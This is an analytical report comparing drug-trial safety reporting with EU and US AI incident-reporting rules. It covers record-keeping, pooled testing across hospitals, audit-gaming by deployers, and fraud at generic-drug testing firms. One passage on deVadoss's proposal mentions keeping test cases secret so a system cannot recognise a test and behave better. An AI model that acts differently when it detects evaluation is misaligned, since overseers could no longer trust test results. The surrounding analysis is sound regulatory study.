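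The two deadlines start at different times. If the sponsor took ten days to decide that the death qualified, the other hospitals might not hear until day 25, although the FDA would have known since day seven. Under the regulation, the 15 days run from the sponsor's decision. A summary on the FDA's website, *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports*, counts them from when the sponsor receives the information, which would be safer for patients. The regulation still requires the sponsor to review safety information promptly and report as soon as possible, so a long delay would be hard to defend.

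Some serious events never reach the other hospitals this way. The sponsor does not have to send a safety report about a reaction that its written information already describes, unless the reaction becomes more common by a clinically important amount. It also does not have to report an event that it reasonably judges unrelated to the drug. These exceptions keep investigators from getting a notice about every patient who falls ill during a long trial, but they depend on the sponsor's judgement.

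Investigators and sponsors don't always meet the deadlines. In fiscal 2024, the FDA inspected 692 investigators and gave 156 of them a Form 483, the document on which inspectors list apparent violations. Slow reporting of adverse events to sponsors was a recurring theme. The FDA also issued the form in 31 of 125 sponsor inspections, where late safety reporting was also a theme. These totals cover all kinds of violation, so they don't show how many reports were late.

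### One death after an AI error

Suppose an ambulance service in the EU buys an AI tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a use that Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk. The tool gives a man with chest pain a low priority. The dispatcher accepts the ranking, the ambulance takes an hour and the man dies.

Under Article 26, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. If the ambulance service can't reach the developer, it must follow the reporting rules that would otherwise apply to the developer.

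Those rules are in the European Commission's *Article 73*. The developer must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause, and no later than ten days after becoming aware of the death. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which can include a power cut. The developer may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

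The ten days run from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so it is not entirely clear whose awareness counts. If the ambulance service waits eight days before calling the developer, the developer may have ten days left or only two. The more natural reading is probably that the deployer's date matters only when the deployer has to file the report. A developer can avoid the argument by requiring same-day notice in its contract with the deployer.

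The two articles also seem to start at different times. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for developers' reports, but deployers' duties for Annex III uses begin only on 2 December 2027. For 16 months, a developer may have to report incidents that its customers have no duty under the Act to mention. (The doubt over whether any system legally counts as high-risk yet applies here too.)

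Other ambulance services might never hear about the death. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system, but they go to the authorities, and Article 73 doesn't require the developer to tell its other customers. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct the system and inform deployers where applicable. A developer that blamed the ambulance service's settings could decide this duty did not apply. The authority could still order a recall, which would alert the other services.

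In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026 and allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Both laws concern catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which is far more harm than one badly ranked emergency call would cause.

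| Latest time | Drug trial in the US | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Investigator tells sponsor | Deployer tells developer, then authority | No duty on deployers |
| 24 hours | | | California: developer reports an imminent danger to life |
| 2 days | | Developer reports a serious disruption of infrastructure | |
| 3 days | | | New York: developer reports a critical safety incident |
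| 7 days | Sponsor tells the FDA of an unexpected death | | |
| 10 days | | Developer reports a death | |
| 15 days | Sponsor tells the FDA and all other investigators | Developer reports most other serious incidents | California: developer reports a critical safety incident |
| No set day | | Developer tells other deployers, if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act | No duty to tell other deployers |

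### Where nobody has to report

The note-summarising assistant could contribute to a death without triggering any of the AI reports in the table. Suppose a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and the patient dies after being given the drug. If the assistant is not a high-risk system, Articles 26 and 73 don't apply. If it is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the death must be reported through the separate system for devices. The American laws would not cover a single death of this kind. The hospital may well have to report the death under its own patient safety rules, but it could describe the cause as a prescribing error without mentioning the software.

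Near misses are another gap in reporting. If the dispatcher had noticed the chest pain and sent an ambulance anyway, nobody would have been hurt and there would have been no serious incident to report. Article 26 does require a deployer to report when it has reason to think that a tool may present a risk. But a dispatcher who corrects a ranking in ten seconds may not think to report it, and the developer would lose a chance to learn of the problem without anyone being hurt.

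Neither article covers evaluators. If an outside firm finds during a test that the tool misses heart attacks in women, its contract with the developer determines whom it may tell. Article 26 requires the ambulance service to tell people that it uses the tool, but neither article requires anyone to tell the dead man's family that the tool made a mistake.

A contract can close most of these gaps. The 20 hospitals and their developer could agree that a hospital will report any summary error that reached a patient, however the law classifies the product, and that the developer will warn the other 19 within a fixed number of days. The developer's customers outside the group would still depend on their own contracts.

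### Who needs which records

A report is of limited use if nobody can reconstruct what happened. For the penicillin death, investigators would need records from both the hospital and the developer.

| Record | Who usually has it | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The input, such as the patient's file | Hospital | Developer, to reproduce the error |
| The output, exactly as the doctor saw it | Hospital, and often the developer | Investigators, because the model may write a different summary next time |
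| The model version and settings | Developer | Hospital, to know whether its own tests still apply |
| Instructions that the hospital wrote for the assistant | Hospital | Developer, to separate a bad instruction from a fault in the model |
| What the doctor read and decided | Hospital | Regulator or court, to judge whether human oversight worked |
| Changes to the model or the record system, with dates | Whichever organisation made the change | The other organisation |

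Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, reports that business systems often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. A hospital with such a log could prove that an AI summary omitted a patient's allergy, but not whether a recent model update was the reason.

The instructions are easy to overlook because staff can change them in a minute. If a ward manager tells the assistant to "leave out old problems", the assistant might drop an allergy first recorded in 1998. Hydari and Muzaffar call the build-up of such informal rules "rule debt". The rules have no owner, version history or test record, and the organisation eventually has to find and check them all. The hospital could avoid most of that work by saving each new instruction with a date and a name.

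Records also have to be kept long enough. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the bank's tool ranks an applicant last in January and the applicant complains in September, the logs may already be gone. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires investigators in US drug trials to keep their records for two years after the drug is approved or, if it isn't, two years after the study has ended and the FDA has been told. Keeping everything that long would be expensive for an AI service with millions of users, and would mean storing a lot of private information. It seems a fair compromise to keep records of tests and reported incidents for longer than records of ordinary use.

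### Applied Therapeutics and the deleted test data

A sponsor can lose evidence even when the law clearly makes the sponsor responsible for producing it. Applied Therapeutics, a small US drug company, tested the drug govorestat in 47 children with galactosemia, an inherited disorder in which the body can't properly process a sugar found in milk. The trial measured some of its main outcomes with questionnaires and tests on Q-global, a web-based system run by Pearson.

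FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 696833* (2024), a warning letter dated 27 November, reports that the agency gave notice on 25 March 2024 that it would inspect one of the trial's clinics. Two days later, a vendor working for Applied Therapeutics deleted data from Q-global for all 47 children at every clinic, along with the audit trails, the automatic records of who entered or changed each item and when.

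The company told the FDA that the vendor had acted without consulting it. It said it had recovered the data for all but 11 tests from a backup, and that there were PDF and paper copies of the answers and scores from before the deletion. The letter doesn't accuse the company of ordering the deletion, and the timing alone doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything.

The date the company first learned of the deletion is not public. It knew by 3 May 2024, when the FDA's inspectors gave its chief executive a Form 483 that included the deletion, according to Wolf Popper's *Amended Complaint Filed In Securities Class Action Against Applied Therapeutics* (2025), an account by lawyers for the company's investors. The form covered only 11 children at one clinic. By 11 September, when the company described to the FDA what it had managed to recover, it must have known that more was missing.

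The FDA held Applied Therapeutics responsible for the missing records despite the vendor's action. Sponsors must let the agency see, copy and verify trial records, and the agency found that the company had failed to do so. The FDA wrote that the company, as sponsor, "has ultimate oversight of the clinical investigation". Its letter, like the Ketek letter, doesn't mention any written transfer of duties.

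The paper copies were an inadequate substitute because they could show a child's score, but without the audit trails the FDA could not check whether anyone had changed it. A screenshot of an AI summary has a similar weakness because it preserves the words but not the model version or settings that produced them.

The FDA's second finding was about information that the company already had, so a better archive would not have prevented the problem. Between March and June 2021, clinics gave children 80% of the planned dose because the supplier had mislabelled the drug. The company told the clinics about the mistake on 17 June 2021. Yet in its application to the FDA in December 2023, it reported the planned doses as if the children had received them.

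The company promised to keep its own backups, including backups of data on other companies' systems, and to stop vendors from deleting files. The FDA still found its plan too vague. Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025) recounts that the agency had meanwhile declined to approve the drug and that shareholders sued. According to the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, a court approved a settlement in March 2026 in which the company agreed to give investors $15 million in cash, plus warrants to buy up to a million shares. The settlement doesn't establish whether the investors' allegations were true.

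The simplest protection would have been to order every vendor, on the day the FDA gave notice, not to delete anything. AI developers and deployers could agree to delete nothing after any serious incident. The AI Act's rule is narrower and applies to developers. During an investigation, they must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later analysis. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that the Commission's draft guidance also covers this duty. Developers don't need permission to make the change, so they can still fix a dangerous fault quickly. But they should first save a working copy of the old version, or nobody will be able to reproduce the failure.

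### When the duty and the evidence are in different places

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and a rejected applicant asks why she ranked 90th out of 100. The bank has her application and the ranking, but the developer knows which version of the model produced the ranking, what that version gave weight to and whether it had problems assessing people with career breaks. Unless the contract gives the bank access to that information, the bank may be able to tell her little more than that the tool ranked her 90th.

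As Hydari and Muzaffar point out, the technology that produces an answer and the evidence needed to defend it can belong to different organisations. A bank can switch to a new AI supplier in an afternoon, but it would still have to explain the decisions it made with the old supplier's system, and it may no longer be able to get that supplier's records.

The developer may in turn need information that the deployer holds. After the ambulance death, Article 73 requires the developer to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the ambulance service has the recording of the call and knows how busy the dispatcher was. It alone may know whether the dispatcher saw a warning on the screen. If it refuses to share this information, the developer can test the model for weeks without learning that the caller's address had been cut off.

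Developers can receive even less information about harm when a military uses their systems. The US military uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, to help find targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

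Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026), The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school. It has therefore not been established that Claude contributed to the strike or that anyone used it to choose the target.

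Even so, more than three months after the war began, Anthropic's chief executive could not say whether Claude was involved in one of the war's worst reported strikes. If Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude was involved, it cannot look for a fault in the model. It also cannot check that human review worked as Amodei described without records of what the officers saw and how long they had to decide. The reporting laws would not have helped, because the EU AI Act excludes military uses and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

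### How much a deployer should tell the developer

The case for telling developers more is strong, because a hospital that doesn't report a missing allergy leaves patients elsewhere exposed to the same error. But deployers have three serious objections, which can't all be answered in the same way.

Privacy is easiest to protect in the first report. The hospital could send the date, the model version, the type of error, how badly it hurt the patient and whether the doctor relied on the summary. The developer would learn that the assistant had left out an allergy after an update without reading the patient's file. In a small town, a date and a death may be enough to identify someone, so the hospital could give the month instead of the day. The developer would need details from the full file only if it could not reproduce the error, and the outside physician named in their agreement could then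 read the file.

Secrecy is a harder problem, especially for an army. The US government has argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that an appeals court accepted this argument in September 2026, when it upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. A company that can watch its model at work might learn about military operations, so the military has good reason to refuse live access.

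A developer can be told about a failure without being able to watch or change the system. A Pentagon official could tell the developer in confidence whether anyone used Claude for a particular target, which version they used and whether its output was wrong. Even that might reveal something about how the military works, and the military may reasonably hold back details. But it is much harder to justify never telling the developer that its model gave a dangerous answer, because the military will probably keep using the model.

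Fear of liability may be the most common obstacle to reporting, since a hospital's report can become evidence in a lawsuit against it. Latham & Watkins warn that reports also often lead to enforcement measures by regulators, which can include recalls. US drug rules reduce the fear a little by stating that a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and that the sponsor may deny that it is one. Article 73 has no similar clause.

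The hospitals and the developer could agree in their contract not to treat each other's reports as admissions of fault. That clause would not bind an injured patient, who never signed the contract, and it should not, because the patient may have no way to find out what went wrong except through those reports. A hospital's lawyers might therefore still advise it to say as little as possible. They should also consider that a second patient could die from the same error if the hospital keeps quiet.

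Fuller reporting could also overwhelm the developer. If 20 hospitals reported every clumsy sentence, a report of a missing allergy might wait in a queue for days. Drug rules deal with this by requiring evidence of a causal link before a sponsor sends an urgent report. AI developers could ask for immediate notice of any error that reached a patient and a monthly count of the rest.

The developer also has its own interests, and it might use a hospital's report to prepare its defence, or fix the fault without telling its other customers. The hospital should therefore get something in return for reporting, such as a written answer within 30 days on what the developer found and whom it warned.

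## Combining the results of many deployers

Suppose all 20 hospitals test the note-summarising assistant and none finds a serious omission. The developer will want to tell the next buyer that the assistant is safe. How strongly the developer can honestly claim this depends on how many summaries the hospitals checked and whether their results can validly be combined.

### Twenty hospitals that see no failures

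Each hospital has compared 150 summaries with the full files and found nothing seriously wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a rule for such records. If a complication hasn't occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, its rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

For one hospital, 3/150 is 2%. If the assistant failed in 2% of uses, the chance of 150 good summaries in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 150, which is just under 5%. The hospital can therefore rule out failure rates above about 2%, but not a rate of 1%, which would still give a 22% chance of no failures in 150 uses.

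Together the hospitals have checked 3,000 summaries. If their configurations and uses are comparable, they can exclude failure rates above about 0.1% (3/3,000), a limit 20 times lower than any of them could reach alone. That limit is still too high to call the system safe. If the hospitals produce 2,000 summaries a night in total, a rate of 0.1% would mean two serious omissions every night. And if only 12 of the hospitals have staff who can test, the total falls to 1,800 summaries and the limit rises to about 0.17%.

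The rule also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed a failure. When a study reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers rated the same cases, and individual reviewers recognised an estimated 6% to 93% of the true adverse events, with an average of 65%. If the hospitals' reviewers caught 65% of serious omissions, their 3,000 clean checks would rule out only serious omission rates above about 0.15%.

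### A failure in one use out of 1,000

Now suppose the assistant leaves out an allergy once in every 1,000 uses, and each hospital uses it 500 times.

| | One hospital | All 20 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 500 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chance of seeing none | 61% | Less than 0.01% |
| Chance of seeing two or more | 9% | More than 99.9% |

In a typical outcome, 12 hospitals would see no failures, six would see one, and two would see more than one. A hospital with a single failure can't tell a faulty assistant from bad luck, so it might reasonably carry on. All 20 could behave sensibly and still miss a fault that has affected ten patients.

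If the six hospitals with one failure each dismissed it as a fluke and told nobody, only about four of the ten failures would reach whoever adds up the results. These would all come from two hospitals, which might then be blamed for using the assistant badly. This is a good reason to make the duty to report cover single errors.

Hospitals should also send a report when they find no failures. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary when asked. This is fairly good evidence that there were none if 99% of residents answered, and poor evidence if 10% did. A hospital's 500 checked uses without a failure can be added to the total only if the hospital reports them.

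Whether ten failures are too many depends on what the parties agreed to accept. If they had set the limit at one failure in 2,000 uses, they would expect five in 10,000 uses, and the chance of ten or more would be about 3%. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends this kind of calculation for drugs. It also suggests repeating the calculation with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for unreported cases.

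### What can spoil the total

Drug companies often combine trials because a single trial is too small to reveal rare harms. The FDA's guidance *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (HHS, 2005) advises them to confirm first that the trials had reasonably similar designs and ways of detecting and measuring harm. The patients should also be fairly similar in anything that affects the risk, such as the dose they received.

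For an AI system, the configuration is the most obvious thing to check. Suppose the developer updates the assistant after 8,000 of the 10,000 uses, and all ten failures come from the new version. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, but the current version fails in 0.5% of uses. An update can also weaken the evidence from checks that found no failures. If it arrives halfway through the 3,000 checks, only 1,500 concern the current version, so the hospitals can exclude only failure rates above 0.2%.

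The hospitals that volunteer for a test may also differ from later customers. They probably have tidier records and doctors who are keener to check a summary. The FDA's guidance generally excludes the earliest drug trials from the total, partly because many of their participants are healthy people who are unlikely to have the reaction in question, so including them would make the drug look safer. Including patients with one-page files could likewise make the assistant look safer, because their files contain little that a summary could leave out.

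If 20 hospitals all test an AI assistant on the same 150 stored patient files, they have 3,000 results but only 150 different patients. Repeating a file can show whether the assistant's answers vary, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only with a kind of patient missing from the set.

The hospitals also need to agree on what counts as a failure. The guidance warns that the label "constipation" could hide cases of toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the bowel. Similarly, one hospital might record a missing penicillin allergy under "incomplete summary", the same label it uses for missing phone numbers. Using too many labels can also hide a problem, for example if hospitals count missing allergies separately for each drug.

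Someone should also find out why any hospital left the test early. For patients who drop out of drug trials, the guidance calls vague explanations such as "withdrew consent" unhelpful, because the real reason may be a stroke. If a hospital stops using the assistant after a frightening mistake and nobody records why, the combined results may leave that mistake out.

If the hospitals' results differ widely, the developer should publish the range instead of a single average, as the guidance recommends for drug trials. The developer also shouldn't dismiss a bad result from one hospital just because the combined result looks good, especially if that hospital ran a better test than the others.

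For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the conclusion drawn from test results can depend on what counts as one use. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a test of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with four stages. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage ten times, and the agent fails all 40 times. They then calculate how many attempts the agent could make in actual use before the evaluator could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task was at most 1%. The result is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps every stage it has completed. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in actual use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

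### Deployers who gain from a good result

Adding hospitals reduces the effect of luck on the total, but not the effect of a bias they share. A hospital may have a reason to decide that a missing allergy was the doctor's mistake, for example because it has announced the assistant to its staff, negotiated a discount or promised its board shorter handovers. If most of the 20 hospitals have this bias, a bigger test will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

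A hospital's conflict of interest is easier to overlook than a paid evaluator's because the hospital seems to be, and mostly is, on the patients' side. Disclosing the conflict helps, but it doesn't tell a reader how far to adjust the result. The outside physicians who compare live summaries with full files offer better protection, especially if they don't know which hospital a case came from. They should examine a random sample of the summaries the hospital passed as well as its suspected failures. Otherwise, the hospital would control which cases they saw.

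### deVadoss's model of a deployer's declaration

A deployer can also report every failure accurately and still get a good result, by testing the system mainly on easy cases. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) models a deployer that must declare where it will use an AI system, and in what proportions, before an auditor tests the system. The auditor then draws test cases in those proportions. In the paper's main example, the system passes if it fails at most 11 of 400 cases, a result that supports a claim that its failure rate is below 5%.

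Suppose a hospital will make half its summaries on an ordinary ward, where the assistant fails in 1% of uses, and half in intensive care, where it fails in 11%. The true failure rate is 6%, and the assistant would have about a 0.2% chance of passing a test that matched this mix. If the hospital falsely declares that 90% of uses will be on the ordinary ward, the tested rate falls to 2% and the chance of passing rises to about 89%.

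deVadoss's remedy is to compare the declaration with actual use and charge a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the differences between the declared and actual shares, so on average the deployer pays least if it tells the truth. But a small lie is cheap. Halving the lie cuts the penalty by three quarters, while the benefit falls only by about half. However heavy the penalty, some slight exaggeration will usually still pay.

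The penalty does limit how much a lie can hide. In the model, the true failure rate can exceed the declared one by at most

½ × (highest rate − lowest rate) × √(C ÷ λ)

where C is the number of settings and λ is the weight of the penalty relative to the value of passing. For the hospital's two settings and a weight of ten, the most it could hide is about 2.2 percentage points. Quadrupling the penalty would halve that. A regulator would therefore choose the penalty according to how much hidden failure it could tolerate.

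deVadoss simulated 500 invented deployments with eight settings each. Without a penalty, deployers did best by telling the truth in only 2% of them, and systems that failed too often passed 46% of the time. With a weight of ten, honesty was the best policy in 88%, and the bad systems passed 0.2% of the time, about as often as they would have with honest declarations.

Tests may leave out some uses entirely. If the untested uses make up a share ρ of the total, then in deVadoss's model the worst-case loss from deciding without that evidence is at least ρ/2, however thoroughly the auditor tests everything else. The auditor doesn't know whether the system always fails in those uses or never does, so either allowing or forbidding them could be a mistake. If 10% of the hospital's summaries are for patients arriving from other hospitals and nobody tests any of these, the worst-case loss is at least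 the harm of five failures per 100 summaries, and another thousand tests on the ordinary ward wouldn't lower that minimum.

Small groups of patients raise a similar problem even when the test includes them. In one of deVadoss's examples, a group makes up 1% of uses and the system fails for it 15% of the time, three times the limit. An audit of 400 cases would include about four from this group, and the system would pass 85% of the time. The auditor would need 312 of the group's cases to give a system that was good enough for the group a reasonable chance of proving it. A test that samples all uses in proportion would need 31,200 cases to include that many.

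The hospitals' clean record has the same weakness. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the 3/n rule both to whole populations and to groups defined by age or gender. If a group makes up 1% of patients, about 30 of the 3,000 summaries would concern it, so the hospitals could exclude only failure rates above about 10% for that group. They could save reviewing time by selecting that group's files. But in a live test they would still have to wait for enough of these patients to arrive, and 20 hospitals would collect 312 of them much sooner than one.

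All of deVadoss's numerical evidence is synthetic. He tested no language model and observed no real deployer, and he designed the simulations after drafting the results they illustrate. The arithmetic for small groups still holds. The penalty is more speculative because it requires someone to see how deployers use a system. He suggests that cloud platforms or app stores could do this. The penalty might also punish an honest deployer. A hospital could declare its plans truthfully, then find that its doctors liked the assistant enough to start using it in intensive care.

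DeVadoss also proposes choosing test cases at random from real use and keeping the list secret until afterwards, so that the system can't recognise a test and behave better. The secrecy would also stop a hospital from taking extra care over the test cases. The method works only if someone independent judges the outcomes, which he treats as an institutional problem that statistics can't solve.

### How a drug trial reviews its data centrally

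The sponsor of a drug trial must look at the combined data even if no single hospital has reported anything alarming. Suppose the blood pressure trial has 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo. Over a year, 26 of the 2,000 have heart attacks, about one per hospital. Heart attacks are common in older people with high blood pressure, so no investigator has reason to suspect the drug. Only someone with the totals can see that 18 of the 26 were taking the drug.

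One case of liver failure can be enough to suspect a drug, but one heart attack usually isn't, because heart attacks are common without the drug. The safety-reporting rule in eCFR requires the drug's sponsor to compare the rates of such events with and without the drug. A higher rate among treated patients can trigger the same safety report as a single rare injury. The sponsor must also review relevant findings from other companies' studies, animal tests and foreign regulators.

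Medtech Insight's *Aggregating Adverse Events Data Should Be Sponsor Responsibility* reports that the FDA wants investigators to track events at their own sites and sponsors to track the totals. The FDA's 2021 draft guidance for sponsors describes a written plan for doing so. The plan should name who reviews the data, who analyses them and who decides whether to report. It should also state how often the data are reviewed and which events the sponsor expects whether or not patients take the drug. The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2025. According to the FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), the final version revised the methods for combined analysis so that reviewers less often need to learn which patients received the drug.

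A statistician's blog post, *FDA guidance "Sponsor Responsibilities"* (2025), explains that the sponsor may choose a person or committee to do the review but keeps final responsibility for judging whether the drug was the cause.

The sponsor may have to act on uncertain evidence. If the drug had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 18 to eight would occur about 8% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 2021 draft warned that waiting for a significant difference could unduly delay a report when other evidence points to the drug. For the note-summarising assistant, a plausible explanation, such as a recent change to the allergy field, should likewise count for more than whether the number of failures has reached ten.

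Sponsors can also agree on a warning level in advance. Otherwise, people who want a trial to continue can always ask for a few more patients. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, sets the warning level at two serious events among the first 13 to 27 patients, five among the first 62 to 79 and ten among the first 158 to 177. At each level, there is at least a 90% probability that the true rate of serious events exceeds 4%, the highest rate the researchers would accept.

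Regulators disagree about how far to trust the sponsor's review. DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* reports that the US system relies on the sponsor to decide which events to report, while EU regulators prefer to receive every individual report of a serious, unexpected reaction that the sponsor or the investigator suspects the drug caused. The EU regulators worry that a sponsor might miss a pattern. The US approach avoids sending regulators large numbers of uninformative reports, but if the sponsor is careless or self-interested, nobody else may have enough data to notice.

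### Who should own the combined result

The duty table for the 20 hospitals has rows for checking summaries and reviewing injuries, but none for combining the results. Even if every hospital performed all these duties, the fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses could go unnoticed. The table needs another row naming an organisation that must combine the results and act on them.

The developer is the best choice to combine the results, because it is the only party with a link to every customer, including those outside the group, and it wants to make the safety claim. But it has an obvious interest in a favourable result, so it could pay an outside statistician to do the analysis and send the results to the developer and the hospitals' safety panel at the same time. The developer would still be accountable for a missing or late analysis, as a sponsor is.

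Each hospital needs to give the statistician only the number of uses, the number it checked, the number of failures of each kind, the configuration, and who judged the results. The published range can leave out the hospitals' names so that none of them has to show a bad result to its rivals. Comparing the assistant with doctors who read the full files would take more work, but it is needed to tell whether the assistant misses more allergies than doctors do.

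The EU AI Act requires monitoring after sale for high-risk systems, but deVadoss points out that it doesn't specify how confident anyone must be in a safety claim or how long the claim stays valid. He argues that a claim should give a failure rate, a level of confidence, the uses it covers and an expiry date. For the assistant, the developer could state that reviewers found no serious omissions in 3,000 summaries that one version wrote on adult wards, which would rule out a failure rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The claim would expire when the developer changed the model, and a children's hospital would know that it wasn't covered.

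## Who is penalised when delegated testing fails

The claim that reviewers found no serious omissions in 3,000 summaries would be worthless if the reviewers had made up their results. Drug regulators have several times faced made-up test results for generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones. A company that wants to sell a copy often pays an outside firm to run a bioequivalence study, which tests whether the copy delivers the same amount of the drug to the body as the original. One firm may run these studies for many companies, so a single dishonest firm can cast doubt on hundreds of products.

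### Three testing firms and their clients

Cetero Research, a US contract research organisation, measured drug levels in blood samples at a laboratory in Houston. It paid its chemists by the number of tests they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. In April 2009 an employee warned the company that chemists were falsifying data, and in June he phoned the FDA. The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* reports that inspections and an audit later found falsified documents and manipulated samples.

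About 100 drugs on sale in the United States, 81 of them generics, had relied at least partly on the Houston laboratory. The FDA told companies to repeat the oldest studies or reanalyse the stored blood. For studies from March 2008 to August 2009, it accepted an independent audit instead. Companies could use the auditor Cetero had hired, as long as it followed the FDA's plan and checked all of Cetero's part of the study.

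In April 2012 the FDA gave companies six months to respond. A year later it had received new evidence for only 53 drugs and had finished reviewing 21. By then it had taken none of the drugs off the market, though some companies had withdrawn their own. According to FDA's *Watson Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of an Abbreviated New Drug Application* (2020), the agency asked one of the companies, Watson, for new data on a painkiller in August 2011. It withdrew the drug's approval nine years later because Watson had repeatedly failed to supply the data. Cetero itself filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and its successor did the same in 2013.

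The European Medicines Agency (EMA) found 12 medicines in the EU whose applications included studies from Cetero Research's Houston laboratory. EMA's *Medicines studied at Cetero Research facility* lists seven generics that the agency recommended suspending until their makers supplied reliable data. The other five stayed on sale because the evidence supporting them did not depend on Cetero's work.

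GVK Biosciences tested generic medicines in Hyderabad, India. French inspectors found that its staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's activity) over at least five years. According to EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015), the agency recommended suspending around 700 medicines, counting each form and strength separately, and keeping around 300 others that had enough evidence from other sources. The European Commission made the recommendation binding in July 2015. BioSpectrum India reported that the products belonged to companies including Abbott, Mylan, Teva and Zydus.

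Spanish inspectors found irregular data and poor records at Synapse Labs in Pune, India. According to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), only about 35 of the more than 400 medicines the firm had tested for companies in the EU had enough other evidence to escape action, and a second review spared one more before the Commission issued its binding decision on 24 May 2024. The FDA rejected Synapse's data the following month because unexplained anomalies indicated that someone had falsified them.

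| | Cetero | GVK | Synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Falsified documents and manipulated samples | Manipulated electrocardiograms | Irregular data, which the FDA considered falsified |
| Products affected | About 100 drugs in the US and 12 in the EU | About 1,000 forms and strengths in the EU | Over 400 medicines in the EU, and an undisclosed number in the US |
| What happened to the firm | Bankruptcy | Damage to its reputation | The FDA won't rely on its data until it corrects its failures |
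| What happened to its clients | New tests or audits and at least one withdrawn approval in the US, and seven suspensions in the EU | About 700 suspensions | New tests in the US, and suspension or refusal of most products in the EU |

The agencies' notices about these cases do not mention a fine for any of the three testing firms. Their clients bore the direct penalty, losing approvals or having to pay for new studies. Patients took drugs backed by unreliable evidence, but neither agency found signs that the drugs had harmed anyone. Repeating the studies also meant giving drugs to new volunteers. An FDA official told ProPublica, whose investigation of Cetero also appeared in Scientific American, that this was "not totally without risk".

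### Whether clients should pay for a testing firm's fraud

A client can lose approval for its product because a contractor faked the evidence, even if the client did nothing dishonest. This is harsh, but approval depends on evidence, and faked evidence is unreliable no matter who faked it. If clients could keep their approvals whenever a contractor was to blame, they would have little reason to choose an honest contractor.

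GVK BIO argued that the EU had gone too far. The inspectors had found duplicated electrocardiograms in nine studies, but the company quoted the French agency as writing that these recordings were not essential for showing bioequivalence, and as advising against extrapolating the findings to other kinds of trial work at the site. The EMA replied, in effect, that it could not trust the site's other work because so many staff had taken part in the duplication for so long. Taylor (2015) reported in *Asia Regulatory Roundup* that India's government sided with the firm and postponed trade talks with the EU in protest.

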